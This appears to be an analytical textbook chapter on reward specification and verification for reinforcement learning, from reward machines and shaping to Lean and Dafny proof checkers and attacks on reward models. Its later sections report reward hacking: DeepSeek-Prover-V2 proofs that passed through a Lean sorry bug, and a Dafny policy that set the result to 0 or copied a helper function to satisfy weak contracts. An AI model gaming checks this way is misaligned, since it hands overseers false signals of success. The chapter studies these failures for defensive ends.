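The reward machine's memory matters because the robot's position alone doesn't determine the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left to the coffee machine, then right and down twice into the office, for a reward of 1. The same last move without the coffee would earn 0. Such a reward is called *non-Markovian*. Standard training algorithms assume a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Treating the pair (position, reward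 machine state) as the state makes the reward Markov, so the standard algorithms apply.

A robot with four possible moves has 4²⁰ paths of 20 steps, about a trillion, so no test suite will try them all. But a short proof can show that the table conforms to the formula. It uses the claim that the machine is in u₀ exactly when the robot has met neither coffee nor plant, and in u₁ exactly when it has met the coffee, no plant, and no office since the coffee. The claim is true at the start, and each of the six rows keeps it true, so it is true after any number of steps. The robot therefore earns the 1 on exactly the paths that satisfy the formula.

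A formal specification may still not match what the designer wants. In this table, breaking the plant and wandering about forever both earn 0. A designer who thinks a broken plant is worse than a missing coffee must put a negative number in two rows, and the formula doesn't indicate how large that number should be, because it is only true or false of a path. Reward machines also cannot express every reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of counting how often the agent has reached some state, which takes unlimited memory.

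### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The reward machine gives no reward until the coffee arrives, so a robot that starts by moving at random may take a long time to get its first reward. Developers therefore add hints, a practice called *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back yields 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot gets more total reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 project that rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so the bicycle went round in circles.

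Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the hint is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is that the hint changes the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

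For the coffee task, let the potential be 0.5 in u₁ and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. On the four-move delivery described above, the hints are 0.45, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.5. Discounted back to the start, they are 0.45, −0.045, −0.0405 and −0.3645, which add up to zero. The robot gets an early signal at the coffee machine, and the later hints cancel it by the time the robot delivers the coffee. The discounted hints also add up to zero if the robot carries the coffee around forever. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) calculates such potentials automatically from the reward machine's states.

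Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change to a reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based hint can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The format bonus in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*'s mathematics reward is such a change. If a whole reply counts as one action, a potential-based hint adds the same amount to every reply to a given prompt, whereas a bonus for the word "Therefore" favors some replies over others. A developer can establish this from the formula, without sampling any replies. But the theorem only compares a reward with its modified version, and a shaped reward still favors the wrong behavior if the original did.

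### Tasks without a reward, and distances between rewards

Some tasks have no Markov reward at all. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an environment with two states, in each of which the agent chooses action 1 or action 2. The designer accepts every policy except "action 2 in both". In a simplified version where each state comes up once, let the rewards be x₁ and x₂ in the first state and y₁ and y₂ in the second. If the three acceptable policies are to be equally good, then

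x₁ + y₁ = x₁ + y₂ = x₂ + y₁,

so x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂, and the forbidden policy earns just as much. The designer can escape by letting the acceptable policies differ. If action 2 costs 1 in either state, the totals are 0, −1, −1 and −2, and the forbidden policy comes last.

No such workaround exists for the task "make the same choice both times". Both x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂ would have to be larger than both x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, but the first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two. A reward machine that remembers the first choice would solve the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample by constructing new states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines broader classes of difficult tasks, including those that have several objectives or require a particular attitude to risk.

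Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. The second result is especially useful because trial and error cannot produce it.

Developers may also want to know how different two rewards are, such as the versions before and after an edit, without training a policy on each. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes the numbers but still ranks policies in the same order. If a reward is very small, reversing its sign barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking.

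Gleave and colleagues proposed a better distance, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC converts each reward to a standard form in which potential-based hints cancel out, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by hints and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. As the distance approaches zero, so does the maximum loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

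Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this guarantee covers only optimal policies, while real training usually stops short of the optimum. They measure the loss over all pairs of policies and show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Their own STARC distances give both. They also ignore differences that average out, such as between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 2. But unlike EPIC, they can't be computed without knowing how the environment responds to actions.

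The EPIC distance between a checker and the true reward can be small even when the checker can be exploited. For a single prompt, EPIC reduces to the correlation between the two scores. In the "17 + 25" example, if half of the replies in the comparison are correct, the checker accepts all of those, and one reply in 10,000 is a list of numbers that it wrongly accepts, then the correlation is 0.9998 and the distance is 0.01. But a policy that always writes the list earns full reward from the checker and zero true reward. The guarantee still holds, but it has to be loose enough to allow for this policy. The choice of distribution over replies therefore matters here, as it does for a test generator.

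### An exact test of alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask for a verdict instead of a distance. They want a short exam, like a driving test, that establishes whether an agent's reward is good enough for a particular person. They make two assumptions:

1. The person's reward and the agent's reward are both weighted sums of the same known *features* of a state. The person's weights are w and the agent's are w′.
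2. The agent is *rational*, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under its own reward.

The agent is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of an action is the weights multiplied by the feature totals that follow from it. Let Φ(a) be the expected totals if the agent takes action a and then follows the person's best policy. For a to beat b under the agent's weights, they must satisfy

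w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0.

This confines w′ to one side of a plane, a *half-space*. There is one such condition for each combination of a state, an action a that the person considers best there, and an action b that the person considers worse, so a finite environment has finitely many conditions. Brown and colleagues prove that an agent whose weights satisfy all of them is exactly aligned.

Suppose a robot must choose between three routes to the office, each of which counts as a single action:

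| Route | Ordinary squares | Plants stepped on |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2 | 1 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 |
| Long detour | 8 | 0 |

The person's weights are −1 per ordinary square and −50 per plant, so the totals are −52, −6 and −8 and the detour is best. Subtracting the shortcut's features from the detour's gives (4, −1), and subtracting the long detour's gives (−2, 0). A robot with weights w₁ and w₂ therefore has to satisfy

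4w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −2w₁ > 0.

The robot's weights must penalize ordinary squares, and penalize a plant more than four times as much. The weights (−1, −5) pass, although their penalty for a plant is only a tenth of the person's. The weights (−1, −3) fail because the robot would step on a plant to save four squares. The weights (0, 0) also fail because a robot with no penalties may take any route. In this example, a robot is aligned exactly when it meets the conditions, because the person has a single best route. When several actions tie for best, a robot can fail a condition and still be aligned.

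A pass is valid only for this environment. In a building where avoiding the plant takes ten extra squares, the person would still choose the detour, but the robot with weights (−1, −5) would step on the plant. Brown and colleagues proved that two specially built test environments are enough to establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward. The tester must be able to construct those two environments and see the agent's entire optimal policy in each.

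The tester doesn't need to read the agent's weights directly, because with k features, at most k readings of its reward are enough to calculate them. The agent's preferences between pairs of trajectories can replace these readings. Two such comparisons were enough on a small map of an island. In a driving simulator, where Brown and colleagues aimed only for approximate alignment, a six-comparison test classified every agent correctly when a simulated person supplied the preferences. In a pilot, a test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Observing actions alone can never give an exact verdict, because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

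For language models, the assumption of shared features is a bigger obstacle than linearity. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network, and a reward model can calculate its score as a weighted sum of learned features. But the test also needs the person's weights on those same features, and nobody has them. If the person cares whether a cited source exists and no feature tracks this, no set of weights represents the person's reward. An extra feature in the agent's reward is an equally serious problem. If the robot with weights (−1, −5) also got +10 for passing a mirror on the long detour, a tester who knew only about squares and plants would approve it, and it would take the long detour.

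Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption, and suggest that robots could detect a missing feature and ask about it. Rationality is a doubtful assumption for language models too, since they sample from many possible replies and don't always give the one that some reward ranks highest. The list of conditions would also be impractically long, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens.

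### When the translation itself is wrong

Anyone can check the table for the coffee task by hand. Tasks that never end need more complicated automata, and for these, an early translation from logic to reward did not always preserve the meaning of the original formula.

Suppose the robot should keep delivering coffee forever and never step on the plant. In LTL this is G F d ∧ G ¬p, where d stands for a delivery. An automaton for such a formula has *accepting* transitions, and a path satisfies the formula if it takes them infinitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata, which can also have forbidden transitions. They gave a positive reward for accepting transitions and a negative one for forbidden ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any policy that maximises this reward also does, given suitable settings.

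*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples. One problem is that the formula requires infinitely many deliveries, however rare, while the reward increases with their frequency. Suppose one policy delivers every ten steps without fail, and another delivers at every step but has a 50% chance of landing on the plant at the start. The plant is a dead end with no further rewards, so this automaton needs no forbidden transitions. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5. Training would favor the second policy, even though it satisfies the formula only half the time.

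Hahn and colleagues repaired the translation by making the score independent of how often accepting transitions occur. They use a different type of automaton, a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, and add a final state. After each accepting transition, the process jumps to the final state with a small probability, 1 − ζ, and the policy's score is its probability of ever reaching that state. A policy that keeps delivering eventually reaches it, however slowly it delivers, so the reliable policy scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5. Hahn and colleagues prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy with the best score also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. Later work builds on this repair. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) confirms that the original translation fails, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same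 type of automaton as Hahn and colleagues.

How close ζ must be to 1 depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know. In one experiment, a policy went through many accepting transitions but ended up where there were none, so its true chance of satisfying the formula was 0. The learned estimate reached 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

Discounting creates a faithfulness problem even in the simple coffee task. Suppose the robot can choose between a safe route of 30 steps and a route of 5 steps with a 50% chance of slipping onto the plant. The safe route is certain to satisfy the formula. But with γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, while the risky route's is 0.5 · 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. Raising γ to 0.99 gives the safe route the higher return, about 0.75 against 0.48. Alur and colleagues prove that no such correction works everywhere. Even for the task "eventually reach b",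 every discounted reward machine makes a worse policy optimal under some transition probabilities. *Skill Machines* (2022) avoids the difficulty by assuming that actions have deterministic outcomes.

Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after arrival, the average equals the probability of arriving. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for reaching something and for avoiding something. For "infinitely often", they show that no single machine works in all environments, and they leave open whether one could tailor a machine to each environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to translate every LTL formula into such a tailored machine, and gives a learning algorithm that reaches the optimal policy only in the limit.

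### Faithful rewards that come without a learning guarantee

A guarantee that holds only in the limit is weak for anyone who has to stop training at some point. The usual stronger guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which means that the policy is nearly optimal with high probability after a number of interactions that the developer can calculate in advance. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective allows PAC learning only if one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a path satisfies it. "Reach the office within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the office" and "never step on the plant" don't.

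The argument uses two environments that look alike. In the robot example, there are two buttons. Each press of one opens the office door with probability p, and each press of the other drops the robot onto the plant with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which eventually succeeds with certainty no matter how small p is. But the robot doesn't know which button is which, and the probability that N presses reveal anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 presses reveal something only about 1% of the time, and otherwise the robot has to guess. No fixed N is enough for every p, because a small enough p makes N presses unlikely to reveal anything.

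Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for tasks that require something never to happen. Discounted rewards have efficient PAC algorithms but may favor the wrong policy, so the designer must choose between a learning guarantee and a faithful logical objective that favors the right policy. Yang and colleagues list some ways around this, such as adding a deadline or making assumptions about the environment, but a deadline changes the task, and somebody has to check the assumptions.

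These results concern the worst possible environment. On 21 small test environments, with 3 to 122 states each, Hahn and colleagues' method learned the correct maximum probability of satisfying the formula. They could confirm this because their model checker had a complete model of each environment, which a developer training a real robot doesn't have.

### Language models as translators

Formal specification used to require a designer who could write formulas, but language models can now do much of this work. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short instructions for 12 tasks, such as visiting coloured objects in a certain order, and had it produce both the propositions and the reward machine. In 114 of 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines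 were equivalent.

This is strong evidence that translating clear, short instructions is no longer the bottleneck. But the comparison requires an expert's machine, which the designer of a new task lacks. The translator would have to choose between two formulas for "never step on the plant", and no equivalence check can determine which one the speaker meant.

The labelling function is less reliable. An earlier system, ARM-FM (2025), took its labels from the environment's source code, which isn't available to a robot with a camera. Parac and colleagues instead used a model that interprets images. The reward machine helped a great deal. On a grid task that required visiting three colours in order while avoiding triangles, their policy succeeded in 95% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best method without a reward machine. But on a robot-arm task that involved closing and locking a drawer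 and a window, the success rate was 53% with the model's labels and 97% with the true ones. The model had trouble recognising when the drawer and the window were closed.

Small labelling errors matter because their effects persist in the machine's state. If the labelling function wrongly detects a plant at 2% of steps, a walk of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and one is enough to move the coffee machine's automaton to "failed" permanently. When Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels on their grid, success fell to 55% on a task about ordering and 70% on the task about avoiding triangles. Tracking a probability for each machine state, instead of treating every label as correct, raised these figures to 79% and 85%.

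A proof about a reward machine therefore covers sequences of labels, and developers must still test whether the labels match the world. To prove that a policy will deliver the coffee, they also need a model of the environment, including how often the wheels slip. The alignment test and the reward distances can reveal an error only if somebody supplies the true reward, just as a proof checker for mathematics or code depends on somebody stating the right theorem.

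A formal language works best where a program can determine exactly whether each proposition is true. For a language model that manages files, "delete nothing before the user confirms" can be written as G ¬d ∨ (¬d U u), where d is a deletion and u is the user's confirmation. The log of the model's actions records every deletion, but deciding whether a message counts as confirmation takes some judgement. For "explain this idea in economics well", it is hard to name any propositions that a program could check.

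## What proof checkers certify when they give the reward

The coffee robot's reward depended on a labelling function, and an error in that function could make the reward wrong even if the formula was correct. This problem does not arise in mathematics and programming when the policy writes its whole output in a formal language. A proof checker can then check the output directly and accept or reject it, and the result serves as the reward.

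*Lean* is a proof assistant, a language in which people state theorems and write proofs for a computer to check. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks that each step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. During training, the policy receives a formal statement, writes a proof, and gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof.

*Dafny* is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each method (a named piece of code) has a *contract*, whose "requires" clauses state what the method may assume about its inputs and whose "ensures" clauses state what must be true of its result. The policy writes the code, and the verifier looks for a proof that the code meets the contract on every permitted input. The faulty Fibonacci function that passed tests on 0, 1 and 10 could not meet a contract that requires the correct Fibonacci number for every input.

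### The link that the kernel certifies

A score on a formal mathematics task is the end of a chain that usually starts with a problem in ordinary language. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe this chain and the errors that can enter at each stage:

| Stage | Typical error | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | The problem is false or ambiguous | People |
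| From informal problem to formal statement | A condition is missing or mistranslated | People, with help from automatic warnings |
| From formal statement to proof | A step doesn't follow | The kernel |
| From the kernel's verdict to the reported score | The software counts a proof that the kernel never checked | Audits of that software |

The kernel certifies only the third row, that this proof establishes this formal statement. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the same limit for Dafny. If the verifier accepts a program a, then a satisfies φ_given, the specification in the file, but it may not satisfy φ_intended, the specification the designer had in mind.

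A false positive can be a valid proof of the wrong statement, or an output that the surrounding software accepted without checking it properly.

### A statement short enough to read

Proof checking is most useful when the statement is short and the proof is hard. An example is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, or flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The *diameter* of a polytope is the length, in edges, of the shortest path between its two most distant corners. A cube has three dimensions, six flat sides (*facets*) and a diameter of 3. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, writes Δ(d, n) for the largest diameter of a polytope with d dimensions and n facets. The conjecture was that Δ(d, n) never exceeds some fixed polynomial in d and n.

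On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof with a proof in Lean. Huiberts had not looked at the argument but accepted the result, writing in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim".

This was reasonable because the case is unusually favourable. The conjecture can be stated in one sentence using standard concepts, so many mathematicians can compare it with the formal version. They had also discussed the question for years, so nobody could adjust it to suit the proof. A proof is also the only practical check. Huiberts reports, on the word of an AI system, that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, so nobody could build it and measure its diameter.

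Proving the theorem doesn't show that it matters in practice. The conjecture attracted interest because the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems, moves along the edges of a polytope. Huiberts points out that the disproof has little practical relevance for real implementations because they use tricks that this description omits, such as slightly perturbing the problem.

A certificate can also cover less than the papers published alongside it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on "exotic" four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the accompanying Lean proof establishes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, which takes only one such sphere. The formal theorem doesn't include the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.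 The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper, so it doesn't check that paper's reasoning.

Even a well-known problem can have a faulty formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a database of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker statement than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. A training run may use thousands of formal statements, most of which will get far less attention than an Erdős problem.

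### Faulty statements in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 problems across 13 variants of these sets, counting later versions and copies. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a mechanical certificate of the defect itself, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

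Neither number is an error rate, because most findings are warnings about a risky pattern. For each subtraction of natural numbers, for instance, the checker tries to prove that the result can't fall below zero and reports a finding if it fails, even though a person might see that the subtraction is safe. The totals also count some problems more than once. Two of the variants contain the same 485 statements, divided differently into training and test problems, and each contributes the same 74 findings. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects. Nearly all of those 208 are apparently axioms in its files, which assert a fact without proof.

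The full version of FormalMath has 5,560 problems and 141 certified defects, so at most about 2.5% of its problems have a certified defect. The true share of faulty statements could be much higher, because proof checkers can't tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem.

Three examples show how a small slip changes a problem:

- *A missing hypothesis.* A competition problem gives 997 points in the plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between pairs of them include at least 1,991 different points. An early formal version in CombiBench didn't require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false.
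- *A vacuous hypothesis.* Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. The assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model can prove the theorem without considering words at all.
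- *Natural-number subtraction.* A problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for days 1 to 6 and asks when P = 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 4 − 24 comes out as 0 and P as 180. In fact P is 180 on all six days, and the formal statement that P = 160 exactly on day 2 is false.

The vacuous hypothesis makes a problem too easy, while the other two slips make it impossible. A missing condition can also make a problem too easy. One exercise asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The formal version does not require p to be a prime divisor, so the trivial choice p = 1 works.

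These errors both lower and raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were provably impossible as stated. Two provers (models that write proofs) had solved none of the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, by contrast, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates.

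If such statements were used as training tasks, an impossible one would waste computation but do little other harm, because every attempt would earn 0 and an algorithm that compares attempts within a group would have nothing to reinforce. A statement that is too weak would be worse, because it would create false positives, rewarding proofs that avoid the intended difficulty.

People find it hard to judge whether a formal statement is faithful, and the audit itself contains a doubtful case. Its lead example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise about linear maps whose formal version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the theorem needs this condition. But with the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely, the result holds in every vector space, so the formal version is true even though it differs from the textbook.

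Language models can help with the first pass. On 92 problems with known labels, the most accurate model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. Newer models may do better, but at these error rates a person still has to review every alarm.

### Errors in the software around the kernel

A correct statement doesn't help if the software reports success for a proof that the kernel never checked. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward.

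In Lean, the word *sorry* stands in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a file that contains it but prints a warning, and the evaluation software rejects any proof that triggers this warning. The command *apply?* searches the library for a theorem that would complete the current step. Before version 4.20.0, this command could insert a hidden *sorry* without reporting an error. If a particular type mismatch followed, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel or printing the warning. The evaluation software received neither an error nor a warning, so it counted the proof as a success.

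Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the model's claimed proofs relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The three proofs show that the model could use the bug, but not that training made it do so more often.

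Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much the bug can distort results. They tested the smaller (7B) version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. Each solution in their initial count had compiled, and a search for the word *sorry* had found no match. They then had Lean list the axioms each accepted proof used and removed the proofs that depended on *sorryAx*, the axiom that *sorry* invokes.

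| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the sampling budget appeared to add five solved problems, but the audit confirmed only one. The model's weights didn't change, so the extra false positives came from more sampling, not further training. The audit found no false positives from two other provers or on the three other benchmarks. The bug therefore affected one model on one set of problems, where it accounted for up to 44% of the apparent successes.

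Other loopholes require no bug in *apply?*. If a problem file uses *sorry* as a placeholder for a missing proof, Lean records the statement as if it were proved, and a later proof can cite it. The command *native_decide* settles a question by running compiled code, so anyone who permits it must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of "False".

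Lean's community has since released a stricter checker called *Comparator*. It runs the submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof and checks it with the kernel, and can repeat the check with a second kernel called nanoda. One setup that the Lean project hosts keeps the official statement in a separate file from the submission. Comparator also accepts only a conservative set of axioms and disallows *native_decide*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but write that it doesn't address problems such as the *apply?* bug. That may be too pessimistic, because a check of the exported proof should fail if the theorem is missing or depends on *sorryAx*.

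None of this checks the statement. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, comparator verifies solutions automatically, but new problems go through careful review before they enter the benchmark.

### Contracts that the wrong program can meet

Tan's experiments with Dafny show what can happen when a policy trains on faulty specifications. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 618 programming tasks and held back another 265 for validation. Each task included an English description and a Dafny contract, and the policy had to write the code. A program earned 1.0 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

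Tan guarded against the most direct ways to cheat by giving no reward to programs that changed the contract or used a command that disables verification, such as "assume false". The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Some of that reward could be partial credit for programs that only compiled, so the share of programs the verifier accepted at the peak was between 53% and 58%.

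Tan then examined the five validation tasks for which the system had logged outputs throughout training, and found what the thesis calls *specification hacking*. In one task, a packing problem, the contract required only that the result be at least 0. The policy wrote a single line that sets the result to 0. The verifier was correct to accept this program, since it meets the contract on every permitted input, but the program does nothing to solve the packing problem.

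In another task, the policy had to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The contract said that the result must equal *RemainingFarmArea(a, b)*, a helper function defined in the file as ab − a − b + 1. The policy's program just called the helper. Whether this is a false positive depends on the designer's intent. The program returns the right number, so it is usable as software, but a designer who wanted to train the model to find the formula has rewarded it for copying the answer.

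The thesis proposes a *hack rate*, the share of accepted programs that change the contract or use a forbidden command. This measure would miss both examples because they do neither. Tan doesn't report an overall rate of specification hacking, and five tasks are too few to estimate one. But the policy's outputs for these tasks became shorter and more similar during training, which is consistent with training having reinforced the shortcuts.

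To remove faulty tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness to the English description, leakage of the answer, and difficulty. Of these, 1,149 passed. Among tasks from the collection used in the first experiment, 196 of 677 passed. These figures aren't defect rates either, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy and tolerated a little leakage.

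The same small model earned much lower rewards on the filtered tasks, peaking at 0.247 and ending at 0.097. A larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times raised its share of verified tasks from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's summary presents an improvement from 9.7%, the small model's final reward, to 31.1%, but Tan acknowledges in the thesis that the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed together. The lower reward after filtering is also hard to interpret, because harder tasks and fewer shortcuts would both reduce it.

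### Testing what a specification rules out

The packing contract failed because it allowed too many results. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite task, in which the policy must write a specification for an existing program. An obvious exploit is to write a weak specification. Every program satisfies the clause "ensures true", and "requires false" permits no inputs, so there is nothing to prove.

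Let P be the set of input-output pairs the program can produce, and S the set the specification permits. Verification establishes *soundness* (P ⊆ S), which means the specification permits everything the program does, but not *completeness* (S ⊆ P), which means the specification permits nothing else.

Huang and colleagues estimate completeness with *spectests*. They run the program on an input, change the output to a wrong one, and check whether the specification rejects the input paired with the wrong output. For example, a program might return the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong outputs might be 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty list 99. If the specification requires only that the result for a non-empty list is at least as large as every element, it rejects the 3 and accepts the rest, so it scores 1/4. Adding the condition that the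 result must be in the list raises the score to 3/4, and a clause for the empty list raises it to 1.

In training, a specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the reply, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to the spectests it rejects. Without a further rule, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward for vacuous specifications, or for replies that alter the program or add unproved assumptions. A clause such as "ensures m == m" is also vacuous, but it would earn 0.50 if the filter missed it.

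The training helped modestly. With eight attempts per program, the 7B model produced a specification that verified for 16.8% of programs in a separate benchmark, up from 11.2% before reinforcement learning. The average share of spectests rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. A comparison on a smaller model shows why the reward needs both parts. Completeness fell from 22.2% to 19.1% without spectests. Removing the reward for verification instead raised completeness to 29.4% but lowered the share that verified to below its level before reinforcement learning, which is possible because a specification can reject many wrong outputs by also rejecting correct ones.

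Spectests can also expose weak specifications that people already use. For a method that searches a list for an item, the dataset's specification rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. It required the item to be in the list whenever the method reported finding it, but put no condition on reporting that the item was absent. If a task like Tan's used this specification, a program that always answered "not found" would earn the full reward.

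A developer could run the same check on contracts before using them as rewards. Given a reference solution to the packing problem, a few wrong outputs would show that the condition "at least 0" permits almost any output. Huang and colleagues built 58,256 spectests for 5,002 programs for about $250 in model calls, so price is not much of an obstacle.

The check needs a correct reference solution, because any bug in that solution would carry over into the spectests. It also suits tasks with a single correct output, since in other tasks an altered output might be correct too. It can't detect a leaked answer. The farm contract would pass every spectest because it permits only the correct area, but a policy could still earn the full reward by calling the helper.

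## The case for attacking reward models before training

Nobody can write a contract for "explain this idea in economics well". For such tasks, developers train the policy against a reward model learned from people's choices, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The reward model is a neural network, often with billions of parameters, and there is no written rule to check it against. Developers can still run it on any reply, so the remaining option is to look for replies it scores wrongly.

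The main argument for attacking a reward model, and not just testing it on a fixed list of cases, is that training pushes the policy towards any reply that the reward model overrates. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy as an adversary for this reason. An attack that searches for high-scoring replies can find overrated ones before training, including some that nobody thought to put in a test set.

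### A score learned from choices

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, the reply that people chose and the reply that they rejected. The model scores both replies, and training minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for the Bradley-Terry model of preferences as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a reply's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected reply's.

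The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 points to both does not change it, so no test can check whether a score of 7 is "correct". The loss also puts no direct constraint on replies that are missing from the data, so many scoring functions fit the same choices equally well but score other replies differently. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models that differed only in the random order of their data. They still found replies that one model rated above average and the other rated very low.

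Rules such as ignoring a trailing space specify only part of what the designer wants. The rest has to come from the recorded choices, which may be biased. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined reward models trained on preference data that favored replies containing "AI". Three designs intended to be robust still preferred such replies, one of them in 96.8% of comparisons. Reward models trained on other data preferred them in only 13% to 30%. The biased models would have passed a test that took its correct answers from the biased data.

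### What benchmark accuracy predicts

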